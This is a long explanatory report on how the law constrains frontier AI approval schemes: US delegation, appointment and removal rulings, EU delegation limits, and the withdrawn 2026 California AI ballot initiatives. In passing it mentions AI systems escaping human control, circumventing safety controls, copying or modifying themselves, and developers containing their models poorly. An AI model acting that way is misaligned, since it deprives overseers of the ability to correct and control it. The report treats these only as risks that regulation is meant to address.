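After the 2025 ruling, an article on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, argued that the Court seemed to be losing interest in a stricter rule on delegation. The article said this was most likely because the Court had already addressed its concerns by requiring agencies to have clear authority for major decisions and by ending judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Both changes make it risky for a president to build an approval scheme on existing statutes.

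*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned an Environmental Protection Agency plan to move electricity generation from coal towards gas, wind and solar. The agency had based the plan on a seldom-used section of the Clean Air Act. The Supreme Court ruled that an agency claiming a power of such economic and political weight must point to clear authorisation from Congress. Congress had considered similar schemes and declined to pass them, which counted against the agency.

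In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled a 40-year-old doctrine that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means, although an agency's view may still persuade them.

President Biden's 2023 AI order based its reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry and direct goods and services to national defence. If a later president used the same law to ban frontier releases that lacked approval, a developer would argue that no president had used it that way in more than 70 years, and that Congress had passed none of the AI licensing and approval bills its members had proposed since 2024. Under *West Virginia*, the developer would probably win.

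The government's best defence would be national security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in 2025 that the major questions doctrine should not apply there. But in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) the Court held that a 1977 law on economic emergencies did not authorise the president's tariffs, so claiming an emergency does not guarantee that the government will win. The export controls that Commerce used against Anthropic in June 2026 are open to the same objection.

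A new statute would largely solve the problem. The FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary express power to suspend or restrict a model. Because the bill would make that power exclusive, a developer could also sue to stop an order that used an older law to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk.

Clear drafting still matters, because judges rather than the secretary would decide what "imminent" and "material" mean. *Loper Bright* does let Congress explicitly leave a term's meaning to an agency. The U.S. House of Representatives bill does this for "substantial modification", a change to a model that requires a new risk assessment, by directing the under secretary to write the criteria. It could do the same for "imminent". The sponsors should also fix the bill's repeated references to lettered subsections of a definitions section that has only numbered paragraphs. A court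 would probably work out what the references meant, but a company facing a $10 million daily fine would have a strong reason to dispute them.

### When a private body does the government's work

Private organisations help run many federal programmes. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set rules for the rest of the industry, partly because those producers' interests often conflicted with those of the companies they would bind. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a law under which private boards only made recommendations, which a government agency could approve, reject or change.

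The Court found that the telephone fund passed this test too, because the FCC has the final say. A private non-profit company estimates the fund's costs and the telephone companies' revenue. The FCC reviews the estimates and publishes the resulting rate, then has 14 days to change it before it counts as approved. SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* describes the company's contribution as "non-binding advice".

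FINRA, the brokerage industry's private regulator, tried to expel a brokerage called Alpine Securities in a fast-track proceeding. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA could not do so until the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because an expulsion that took effect at once could put the firm out of business before the SEC acted. The court let FINRA continue its own proceeding.

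Horse racing has produced the most detailed rulings. In 2020 Congress put a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of national rules on doping and track safety, with oversight by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). At first the FTC could check only whether the rules were consistent with the law. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the authority's policy. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down this arrangement in 2022. Congress then let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules, wording borrowed from the law that governs FINRA and the SEC.

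In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (11 June 2026), the Fifth Circuit accepted that this change cured the problem with the rules but struck down the authority's enforcement powers. The authority can investigate, issue subpoenas, search premises, impose fines and sue without asking the FTC. A veterinarian who had left two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer got a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban. The FTC can reverse such penalties, but the court thought its review came too late because the private body had already done the enforcing. It compared the arrangement to letting car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers, with the police reviewing the fines afterwards.

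The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, disagrees. It has rejected the same challenge twice, most recently on 17 December 2025, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026). Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket* reports that the court requires the government agency to keep authority over how the law is carried out. On that view, the FTC's power to review penalties and rewrite the rules is enough. The Supreme Court paused an earlier version of the Fifth Circuit's ruling in October 2024 and later told that court to reconsider it in light of the telephone case, but the Fifth Circuit reached the same result. In a July note, *Off to the Races* (2026), the law firm FBT Gibbons expected the case to return to the Supreme Court.

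### What this means for AI evaluators

An evaluator under the FRONTIER Act would have much less power than the horseracing authority. It could not fine a developer, issue a subpoena or sue. If a developer refused access, the evaluator could only report the gap or refer the matter to the US attorney general or to state attorneys general who had signed up to receive referrals. They would decide whether to sue. Since the under secretary would also supervise the evaluator, even the Fifth Circuit would probably accept this arrangement.

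The regulations could still let a private company give binding orders, by forcing developers to carry out whatever their evaluators recommend. The bill tells the under secretary to write provisions on "circumstances mandating corrective action", without making clear whether this means action by developers, evaluators or both. The under secretary could avoid the problem by reviewing a recommendation, hearing the developer and then issuing an order in the department's name. The bill also lacks a clause preserving the rest of the law if a court strikes down one part. Courts usually try to preserve the rest anyway, but adding such a clause would have no downside.

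The standards body that Demis Hassabis proposed would face a harder test, because it would eventually decide whether developers could deploy a model in the United States. To satisfy all of these rulings, a government agency would have to be able to rewrite the body's rules, control its investigations and review any refusal before it did lasting harm. A refusal would hurt a developer much as expulsion would have hurt Alpine, because a model can be out of date within months.

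A private body could therefore clear models with less legal risk than it could block them. A law that let a model go ahead 14 days after a favourable report unless the agency objected would be much like the telephone fund arrangement. If a private refusal became final when the agency failed to act, however, the private body would make the final decision against a company. Congress could instead require an official to confirm each refusal within a short time, and treat the model as cleared if nobody did. This would protect developers, but an overloaded agency might let a dangerous model through.

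The agency would also need staff who could judge the body's work, since courts might not accept supervision that existed only on paper. That reduces one advantage of Hassabis's plan, which is that the government could get expert judgement without developing the expertise itself.

Congress could not avoid these limits by relabelling the body. The Fifth Circuit treated the horseracing authority as private because the government neither created it nor appoints its directors. If Congress set up an AI body and officials chose its board, the body would probably count as part of the government, and the constitutional rules on appointing officials would apply. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that those rules should apply to anyone who wields government power, even in a private body. If the Supreme Court agreed, the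 directors of a private AI regulator would need an official appointment too.

### Who may make binding decisions

Someone who holds a continuing federal position and exercises significant legal authority is an "officer of the United States". The president must nominate the most senior officers, and the Senate must confirm them. Congress may let the president alone, a court, or a department head appoint "inferior officers", who work under the supervision of someone more senior.

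In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a tribunal that can cancel patents. The commerce secretary appoints its judges, and no senior official could reverse their rulings. The Court found this too much power for inferior officers. It kept the tribunal but gave the head of the patent office, whom the Senate confirms, the power to review the rulings.

The commerce secretary would also appoint the FRONTIER Act's under secretary. The bill doesn't say that the secretary can overturn the under secretary's regulations or licensing decisions, but it doesn't protect the under secretary from dismissal, and a department head can normally overrule subordinates. Congress could settle the matter by adding a sentence that gives the secretary a right of review. The emergency orders don't raise this problem because the secretary issues them.

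*Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025) is more useful for anyone who wants scientists to decide. The US Preventive Services Task Force is a panel of 16 volunteer experts who grade preventive treatments, and most private insurers must cover any treatment graded A or B at no charge to the patient. Braidwood, a Christian-owned business in Texas, objected to covering drugs that prevent HIV and argued that the president had to nominate the panel's members and the Senate had to confirm them. The Court held, six to three, that the members were inferior officers whom the health secretary could appoint, because the secretary could remove them at will and could review and block their recommendations before they took effect.

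Congress could build an AI panel the same way. Suppose 16 scientists decided which dangerous abilities a model must not have, and developers had to comply with each decision after 60 days. The panel would probably be lawful if the commerce secretary appointed the members and could dismiss them or veto a decision during the 60 days. The law that created the health panel calls its members independent, but these powers would let a secretary replace scientists on the AI panel who took an unwelcome view. Congress could at least require the secretary to publish any veto and the reasons for it, which would make overruling the experts politically harder.

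### Can an AI commission be independent?

ControlAI wants a bipartisan commission to run its licensing scheme. Congress used to protect the members of such bodies by letting the president dismiss them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this practice in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In his second term, President Trump dismissed dozens of protected officials, including FTC member Rebecca Slaughter, and members of at least eight agencies sued.

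On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect FTC commissioners from dismissal, and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the majority's reasoning that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president, who can hold them to account only by being able to dismiss them. The majority did not fully define executive power, but said that it includes writing binding rules for private parties, deciding cases against them and suing them on behalf of the United States.

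A commission that licensed AI developers or refused to clear their models would do most of these things, so the president could almost certainly fire its members at will, whatever the statute said. The one clear exception is the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. On the same day that it let the president fire a member of the FTC, the Supreme Court upheld protection for the Fed's governors because of what it called a "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI regulator would lack. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes the Fed ruling as narrow and says the administration had not let the governor argue her case before firing her.

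The decision also affects plans that don't involve a new commission. An industry-funded watchdog under the SEC would answer to commissioners whom the president can probably now dismiss. The Court left open whether the president can directly dismiss an inferior officer appointed by a department head, such as the FRONTIER Act's under secretary. The dissenting justices warned that the reasoning might also extend to ordinary civil servants, which could affect the government scientists who test models.

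The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress can also limit a president's influence by requiring Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members for any decision (a quorum), or more than a simple majority of votes. If three members of a five-member commission belonged to the president's party and decisions took four votes, at least one vote would have to come from outside the party. These rules don't stop a president from dismissing members, though, and a commission without a quorum can't act.

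The effect of losing a quorum depends on the kind of scheme. Suppose the quorum is three and the president dismisses three members without naming successors. Under an approval requirement, no developer could release a new model until the commission regained a quorum, unless the law provided for deemed approval. If the commission instead had a power to block dangerous models, nobody could use it. A president could therefore leave seats empty to hold the industry back under the first scheme, or to help it under the second. The law could name a confirmed official to decide whenever the commission lacked a quorum.

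Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that Congress may find it hard to take power back, because a president would probably veto a law that reduced his own authority. Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. It could avoid this problem by making the power expire unless renewed, as the 2025 Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill does after seven years.

An advisory body has more room for independence. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", in a passage quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. An expert office working for Congress could review models, report to congressional committees and publish its findings. It could not block a release, because doing so would be an exercise of executive power, and under existing law it would depend on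 companies or agencies for access to the models.

### The limits in the European Union

EU law limits delegation out of a similar concern about unaccountable power. In *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, had let private bodies run a scrap-metal subsidy scheme. The EU's top court ruled that the executive could delegate only clearly defined powers whose use it could check against objective criteria, not broad discretion over economic policy. This is one reason the European Commission, rather than the medicines agency, formally approves drugs.

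The court relaxed the rule slightly in 2014, when it ruled on Britain's challenge to the European Securities and Markets Authority's power to ban short selling, or betting on a fall in prices, in an emergency. It upheld the power because the law limited it closely. The agency could act only if a threat to financial markets or stability had effects across borders and national authorities had failed to deal with it adequately. It also had to consult other bodies, and its measures were temporary. Another reason was that the agency was a public body subject to judicial review, unlike the bodies in *Meroni*.

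The AI Act avoids most of these questions because the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, is part of the Commission, and the independent scientific panel only advises. If EU lawmakers wanted a separate agency to decide on frontier models, the short-selling case would support an emergency power with listed conditions and an end date. It would give less support to a general power to decide whether a model's risks were acceptable, since that involves the kind of policy choice that EU institutions may not delegate under *Meroni*. The agency could still assess each model and leave the formal decision to the Commission.

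EU treaties also limit how far the Commission can change a law by itself. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, may let it amend "non-essential" parts through a delegated act, but they have to settle the essential parts themselves. Under the AI Act, the Commission can use delegated acts to change the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk, so it could lower the threshold as well as raise it, unlike the under secretary in the FRONTIER Act. It can also use them to add benchmarks and to update the criteria for designating other models as risky and the lists of documents that developers must keep.

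Parliament and the Council each have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If the Commission notified them on 1 February 2027 that it was lowering the threshold to 10²⁴, the change could take effect from the start of May, or from August after an extension. The Commission could not use the same procedure to require developers to get its approval before releasing a model. That would change the Act's basic design, under which developers assess their own models and officials step in afterwards, so Parliament and the Council would have to amend the law.

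### Drafting around the weak points

The table lists the main designs, the argument against each that a court would be most likely to take seriously, and the drafting that would address it.

| Design | Main legal weakness | Drafting that would cure it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval requirement under an existing US statute | No clear authority for such a major power, and no deference to the agency's interpretation | A new law that names frontier models and states the power expressly |
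| Regulator that weighs a model's benefits against its risks | Congress has not said which benefits count | A list of relevant benefits, and a written comparison in each case |
| Emergency orders by the commerce secretary | Judges may read "imminent" more narrowly than the secretary does | A fuller definition, or an express power for the secretary to define the term |
| Private evaluator whose recommendations bind developers | A private company gives orders without government control | An official reviews each recommendation and issues any order |
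| Industry-funded body that can refuse a model | Refusals and penalties take effect before the government reviews them | An agency that can rewrite the rules, control investigations and confirm each refusal |
| Expert panel with binding decisions | Members lack a proper appointment or a superior who can overrule them | A department head appoints and can dismiss members, and can veto decisions before they take effect |
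| Independent commission with power over releases | Protection from dismissal is probably void | Senate confirmation, voting rules, a substitute decision-maker when there is no quorum, and an expiry date |
| EU agency that approves models | Too much discretion for an agency | The agency assesses models and the Commission decides |
| Approval requirement added to the AI Act by delegated act | Changes an essential part of the law | An amendment by Parliament and the Council |

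## How did a California ballot measure propose to approve frontier AI?

Californians can pass laws without their legislature through ballot initiatives, which anyone may draft and which go to a statewide vote if enough people sign a petition. On 1 December 2025, Alexander Oldham, a Californian with no political campaign experience, filed two initiatives on frontier AI. Initiative 25-0034 would have required companies to notify a new state commission before expanding their models' capabilities. The commission could have delayed a company whose safety practices lagged behind a rival's, but not the whole industry. Oldham withdrew both initiatives in February 2026.

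### Which companies and which steps

The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026), as amended on 5 January, set three tests for whether a company was covered. The company had to do substantial frontier AI research in California, which meant having either its main research site or at least 100 people working on frontier AI in the state. It had to meet two of six measures of size, such as a valuation above $10 billion, AI revenue above $500 million a year, or training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also had to control a model whose abilities crossed a threshold that the commission would set and review at least once a year.

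Until the commission set that threshold, a model would cross it if it reached the usual 10²⁶ operations, could work alone on complex tasks for more than 48 hours, or could pass the licensing exams in three of five professions: law, medicine, accounting, engineering and financial analysis.

Under the location test, a developer with fewer than 100 such staff in California and its main research site elsewhere could sell to millions of Californians without falling under the law.

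A company's duties began with a "capability expansion", an increase in a model's abilities, reach or independence that materially raised the risk of harm. The commission would write detailed criteria, but in the meantime any of these would count:

- training or deploying a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or with 50% more than the company's most capable earlier model, whichever was lower
- improving by at least 20% on one of four named benchmarks
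- reaching more than 5 million new users in California within six months
- entering a sensitive field, such as medical diagnosis or law enforcement, for the first time
- letting a model work for more than 24 hours without a human check
- enabling a model to modify, copy or improve itself
- removing or weakening safeguards.

This list would have gone well beyond release to cover training and some internal use, which the three state laws on frontier AI cover mainly through reports. Some of its details were crude. Because the lower computing figure applied, a company that had already trained a very large model would have had to give notice of every later model above 10²⁶ operations, even one smaller than the first. Models would soon have been unable to meet the benchmark test, since one that already scores 85% can't improve by a fifth. Companies could have skipped the notice if they reasonably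 concluded, in writing, that a change did not materially raise any risk. The commission could have audited those conclusions, but a wrong one would have broken the law only if the company had acted in bad faith.

### Seven commissioners and their advisers

The California AI Safety Commission would have had seven members. The governor would appoint three, subject to confirmation by the state Senate, and the attorney general would appoint two. The Senate's rules committee and the speaker of the Assembly would each appoint one. All seven would need expertise in a relevant subject, such as AI safety, corporate governance or the economics of technological change. Commissioners would serve six-year terms, and for five years afterwards they could not work for a company they had regulated.

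No one could serve as a commissioner if they had held a senior job at a covered company in the previous three years or had more than $250,000 invested in one. People with less than $50,000 invested could serve if they stayed out of that company's cases, but Oldham did not say what should happen to people with investments between those amounts. The appointing officials could remove a commissioner only for cause, which included bias in favour of the companies but not bias against them.

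The commission would have made the binding decisions, with non-binding advice from three standing committees, on technical matters, on the economy and jobs, and on governance and ethics. It would have had to make written findings about the technical committee's advice when it wrote its technical definitions, but not when it ruled on a particular company, so it could have ignored its advisers in those rulings without explaining why. It would also have had less need for advisers than the FDA or the Commerce Department, because the commissioners were supposed to be experts themselves. The measure would have let the commission pay specialists more than normal state salaries.

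### Certification against the best rival

Every covered company would have had to keep a protection plan explaining how it would prevent, reduce or pay for five kinds of harm: job losses, safety risks, loss of human control over AI, threats to democracy and dangerous concentration of power. Each year the commission would certify the companies whose plans met "Demonstrated Best Practices" in all five. A practice could count only if at least one covered company had already put it into effect and it was feasible for companies of similar size.

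US pollution law similarly bases some of its limits on what the cleanest plants already achieve. The method is attractive for AI because Oldham's commission would not have had to wait for reliable safety tests. It would only have had to find that one company was taking a precaution that another was not, and the second company could hardly have called that precaution impossible.

The scheme would also have rewarded companies for being careful. A certified company would wait 14 days for an expansion, while an uncertified rival could wait up to 225. For a model that brings in $5.5 million a day, the extra 211 days would cost about $1.2 billion in sales. A company that invented a better safeguard could therefore expand sooner than its competitors until they copied the safeguard.

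But certification depended on more than safety. A company with the safest model in the industry could have lost its certificate because a rival did more for workers who had lost their jobs to AI. This was intentional, because part of Oldham's purpose was to make AI companies pay for such losses. A certificate would therefore have been an unreliable guide to whether a model was dangerous.

The requirement to match the best in all five categories could also have left the commission unable to delay any company. Suppose company A has the best security but a weak plan for displaced workers, company B has the best plan for workers but weak security, and company C is poor at both. Neither A nor B meets the best practice in every category, so the commission certifies nobody. It then cannot delay C, because it could do so only by pointing to a certified company that did better. The commission might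 have avoided this by certifying companies more leniently, but that would have lowered the standard.

### From notice to expansion

A certified company had to file a short notice at least 14 days before an expansion. It could then go ahead unless the commission issued an emergency order, because the commission had no ordinary power to delay the expansion.

An uncertified company had to file a longer notice at least 45 days ahead, with its own assessment of the possible harms and its plans for reducing them. The commission could then write its own assessment. Before objecting, it had to show the company a draft, allow 15 days for a reply and consider that reply, which left it 30 days or fewer to prepare the draft.

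To delay the expansion, the commission had to make four written findings:

- The company's protection plan was materially inadequate in at least one of the five categories.
- At least one certified company had shown that companies of similar size could do better.
- The fault created a material risk of harm.
- Delay was necessary to stop the company from getting ahead of certified competitors with better protections.

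The last finding is odd for a safety law. If a company's model was dangerous but less capable than the leader's, the company might not be about to get ahead of anyone, and the commission would then have struggled to justify a delay, however bad the company's safeguards were.

A delay order could last at most 180 days, and it had to name the fault, the certified company that had avoided that fault and the steps that would fix it. If the delayed company showed that it had fixed the fault, the commission had 30 days to respond. The text did not expressly forbid a second order after the first expired.

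The table applies these rules to a developer that files its notice on 1 March, the date used to compare rules in section one. It counts full days after filing.

| Situation | Earliest lawful expansion |
|---|---|
| Certified company | 15 March |
| Certified company, with an emergency order on 15 March that the commission extends for as long as it can | 28 May |
| Uncertified company, lower-risk expansion, no reply | 31 March |
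| Uncertified company, standard expansion, no reply | 15 April |
| Delay order on 15 April, and the company shows on 1 June that it has fixed the fault | 1 July, if the commission takes 30 days to agree |
| Delay order on 15 April, and the company never fixes the fault | 12 October |

The last row shows the maximum of 225 days, 45 for the notice and 180 for the order. After that, a company that had refused to change anything could have gone ahead with the same fault unless the commission managed to issue another order, so it is unclear whether the commission could have done more than delay it.

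If the commission missed a deadline, the expansion counted as approved, and the company could proceed or ask a court in Sacramento to declare it approved. A request for more information seems to have counted as a reply, but Oldham did not specify how much time it added. He forbade the commission to block a company through excessive requests, and a court would have had to judge case by case what was excessive. It is also unclear what an objection would have done without a delay order. A company could proceed if the commission did not object, which implies that an objection alone could stop it, with no time limit and without the four findings. Given the rest of the timetable, though, an objection was probably meant to be the first step towards an order.

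The measure would have exempted models with freely available weights, but it would have counted publishing the weights as an expansion. The commission could therefore have acted only before publication, and it would have had two weeks to do so if the company was certified.

A company that violated a delay order or an emergency order could have faced a penalty of up to 20% of its California revenue for the period of the violation. For a company that earned $4 billion a year in the state and ignored an order for 90 days, the maximum would have been about $197 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Executives who knowingly allowed a violation could have owed up to $1 million per violation, and releasing a model in defiance of an emergency order could have been a felony if the release created a substantial risk of catastrophe.

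Oldham let companies comply with the orders through measures that applied only to California, apparently to help the law survive a constitutional challenge. A delayed company could have argued that it was free to release the model in the other 49 states. Limiting the orders to California might be reasonable for a harm such as job losses, but an epidemic that began in Nevada would still spread to California.

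### What if every company has the same fault?

The commission could not issue delay orders that held up every covered company. If nobody had demonstrated a better practice in an area, the commission could not delay any company for a deficiency there.

This follows from the comparative standard, and it protects the industry against a commission that wants to halt AI altogether. But it also means the commission could do least about problems the whole industry had failed to solve, such as loss of control. If every covered company had contained its models as poorly as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, the commission could not have delayed any of them for poor containment. A company that adopted better containment would have changed that, but only if it was also certified.

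If every company shared a fault, the commission's only remaining tool was an emergency order. The bar on delaying the whole industry did not apply to these orders, so the commission could apparently have issued one against every company at once. It needed substantial evidence of a clear and present danger of catastrophic harm, an imminent loss of human control, or active circumvention of required safety controls. An order took effect immediately and expired after 14 days, but the commission could extend it by up to 60 days after a hearing with evidence. Within 74 days at most, the companies would have had to solve a problem that none of them had solved before, or the commission would have had to find new grounds for an order.

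Until the commission wrote its own definition, catastrophic harm included the deaths of 10 or more people, the hospitalization of 100 or more, a day-long loss of essential services for more than 100,000 Californians, and tampering with elections. These thresholds are much lower than the FRONTIER Act's, so a model likely to enable an attack that killed 40 people could have qualified under the ballot measure. But the measure required stricter proof, because the AI must have directly caused the harm or be "imminently likely" to. A small chance of an enormous epidemic would not meet that test, although it might be enough under the FRONTIER Act.

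Oldham's version also gave companies a faster way to challenge an order than the FRONTIER Act does. A court had to hold a first hearing within 72 hours if the company asked for one.

### "Approval before proceeding"

Most of this was a notice-and-objection rule with deemed approval, but one clause would have let the commission sort expansions into groups by risk and require "enhanced review, additional assessment, or Commission approval before proceeding" for high-risk ones. Taken alone, that clause would have let the commission create a true approval requirement by regulation.

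This clause is hard to reconcile with the rest of the measure. Elsewhere, the measure let a certified company proceed after 14 days unless there was an emergency, treated the commission's silence as consent, and allowed the commission to delay an uncertified company only after making the four findings. A company with a high-risk model would have argued that these protections covered every expansion, so that "approval" arrived automatically on the 45th day. The commission would have replied that the timetable set no deadline for high-risk expansions, so it could not have missed one. The list of the commission's powers doesn't settle the matter, because it let the commission "approve, condition, or delay" an expansion but did not mention refusing one. A sentence giving high-risk expansions their own deadline and stating what followed if the commission missed it would have removed the doubt.

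The clause may be left over from a stricter version. Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*, which cites the early December text, describes a commission that could issue "capability licenses" and deny expansions. The January text replaced the licences with certificates and the power to deny expansions with a power to delay them. The official petition summary also described something weaker than approval, with companies having to notify the commission, which could limit an expansion if a company's safety plan was inadequate.

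### The companion measure and the OpenAI measure

Oldham's other initiative, 25-0033, was blunter. According to the official summary from the California Attorney General's Office, *Regulates Certain Public Benefit Corporations and Nonprofits Engaged in Artificial Intelligence*, companies would have had to "obtain Commission approval before substantially expanding AI system capabilities". It would have applied only to nonprofits and public benefit corporations, which are businesses that may pursue a stated public good alongside profit.

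*A.G. File No. 2025-033* (California Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026) describes a proposed seven-member commission inside the state's Department of Justice. Companies would have submitted plans for keeping their public promises. The commission would have compared those plans with proposals from yearly public competitions, and it could have issued binding directives. Penalties would have started at 5% of annual gross revenue and could have reached 100% if a company left a violation uncorrected.

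The measure selected companies by legal form, which is a strange way to find dangerous models. Google or Meta could have expanded a model without approval, while a competitor with a public mission would have needed it. That would have given companies a reason to avoid making public commitments. The measure might also have missed its likely targets, because the official summary refers to companies incorporated "under California law" and the public benefit corporations behind OpenAI and Anthropic are registered in Delaware. The Legislative Analyst mentions only a connection with California, so whether the measure covered them would have depended on its exact wording.

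A third initiative, 25-0032, concerned OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and had arranged for a public benefit corporation to run its business. The initiative came from Poornima Ramarao, whose son Suchir Balaji had worked at OpenAI and died in November 2024. Ballotpedia News' *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* lists the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity as its other backer. After an investigation of a year and a half, California Attorney General Rob Bonta said in his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had secured concessions to keep charitable assets for their intended purpose, put safety first and keep OpenAI in California.

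The *California Charitable Fraud Prevention Act* (Ramarao, 2026) would have given agreements like this the force of law. A company could have changed one only with the consent of the attorney general, a new oversight board and a court. At least three quarters of the directors of a controlling nonprofit would have had to be independent of the business it controlled. Ballotpedia News reported that the first version would also have let the oversight board reverse conversions made since January 2024, but that power is not in the amended text's list of the board's general powers.

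Ramarao specified more carefully than Oldham who would choose the experts. A committee of nine, drawn from universities, technology-safety groups and specialists in nonprofit law, would keep a list of at least 30 qualified candidates. Five elected state officials would fill the board's seven seats, and any of them who chose someone outside the list would have to explain why in writing. If an official left a seat empty for 120 days, the committee's nominee would take it unless the official objected within 30 days, so a governor could not have weakened the board just by failing to appoint anyone.

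| | 25-0034 (Oldham) | 25-0033 (Oldham) | 25-0032 (Ramarao) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Large frontier developers with research in California | AI companies that are nonprofits or public benefit corporations | Research nonprofits that restructured, and the businesses that came out of them |
| Body | Independent AI Safety Commission | Commission in the state's Department of Justice | Charitable Trust Oversight Board |
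| Rule on expanding a model's abilities | Notice, with a limited power to delay | Approval by the commission | Review by the board, for developers of "transformative technology" |
| Aim | Match the best safety practices in the industry | Keep public promises | Protect charitable assets and the nonprofit's control |

### What it would have cost

The California Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) estimated that measure 25-0034 would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year for staff, AI specialists, audits and court cases. Fees, yearly charges and penalties would generally have covered these costs. Companies would have paid $250,000 to $5 million to register, then up to 0.5% of their California revenue each year, capped at $20 million. A company would reach that cap with $4 billion in California revenue, so two or three of the largest developers could have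 paid for most of the commission. The cost would be small for the industry, but the regulator would have depended on a handful of companies for its budget.

The Legislative Analyst expected similar running costs for 25-0033, plus a possible start-up cost of millions to tens of millions of dollars from the state's general budget. Neither estimate includes what the companies would lose through delays. The office also warned that either measure could change tax revenue if companies moved research or investment in response, but was unsure whether they would. Oldham had expected some to try, and his text required 90 days' notice before a company moved its main AI research out of California. It also let the commission attach conditions to transfers of important AI assets.

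### How the measures ended

Bonta's office issued official titles and summaries in early February 2026, which allowed supporters to start collecting the 546,651 valid signatures each measure needed. Ballotpedia News puts the average cost of a California initiative campaign in 2024 at nearly $8.5 million, or $15.08 per required signature. At that rate, each measure would have cost about $8.2 million. Oldham, who had worked for years at his family's small boat-charter business, did not have that much money. He said he had written the measures himself with help from chatbots.

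He withdrew both about three weeks later. *Withdrawal of 2011, Related to Artificial Intelligence Worker Protection* (Hackeling, 2026) notified county election officials on 26 February that 25-0034 was no longer in circulation, and a matching memo did the same for 25-0033. Neither memo gives a reason.

Oldham told Politico that he withdrew the measures because of "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI", according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026). He said he had been naive to think he could simply put an idea in front of people, and that he had never planned a serious campaign and wanted only to draw attention to the lack of accountability in AI. SFist describes the pressure as OpenAI's inquiries into his background and its complaint asking the Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the state's campaign rules, to investigate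 his connections with the technology industry.

Oldham's stepsister is a senior employee at Anthropic, and his mother had invested with an entrepreneur who lost a trademark case against OpenAI. Oldham called his stepsister's job a coincidence and said they had not been close since his stepfather's death 20 years earlier. Anthropic said it opposed the measures and had nothing to do with them. Anthropic would probably have had to register under 25-0034, although any company confident of winning a certificate could have benefited if its rivals were delayed.

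OpenAI also suspected a link with the coalition behind Ramarao's measure, which Oldham said he had never heard of. The two sets of initiatives were filed on the same day and share some vocabulary, including "capability expansion". Both proponents amended their texts on 5 January, but that was the last day state law allowed amendments to measures filed on 1 December. None of this shows that they worked together. A large company has every right to ask who is paying for a law aimed at it, but its questions can frighten off someone with no lawyers or staff, whether or not he has done anything wrong.

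CalMatters reported that OpenAI filed its own initiative, on chatbots and children, in December and merged it in January with a competing measure from Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. Ramarao's measure outlasted Oldham's, and in March Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)* still listed it as one that might appear on the November ballot.

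## What limits does the law put on rules made by ballot initiative?

Anyone can file another AI measure for a later California election. The state's constitution would probably let voters create a body that can refuse to approve a frontier model, since they have already required official approval for coastal construction and insurance price increases. Such a law would be hard to change afterwards, because legislators can't freely amend a statute that voters have passed.

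### From petition to ballot

Under Article II of the California constitution, reprinted in CALI's *Initiative, referendum, and recall*, a petition for a new statute needs signatures equal to 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, and a petition for a constitutional amendment needs 8%. For 2026, an amendment needed about 875,000 signatures, while each of Oldham's proposed statutes needed 546,651. Oldham had 180 days, until 3 August, to collect signatures for initiative 25-0034, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026).

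That was too late for the November 2026 ballot. A measure goes to the next general election held at least 131 days after it qualifies, so the deadline for that ballot was 25 June. Unless the governor called a special election, a campaign that used all 180 days would have waited until November 2028, when a text from December 2025 would have been almost three years old.

About one in 15 initiatives proposed in California has become law. Klaus, Singer and Baldassare (2025), in *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy*, count 2,152 initiatives submitted since the process began in 1911. Of these, 19% qualified for the ballot, and voters passed 35% of those that qualified.

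### What an initiative may not do

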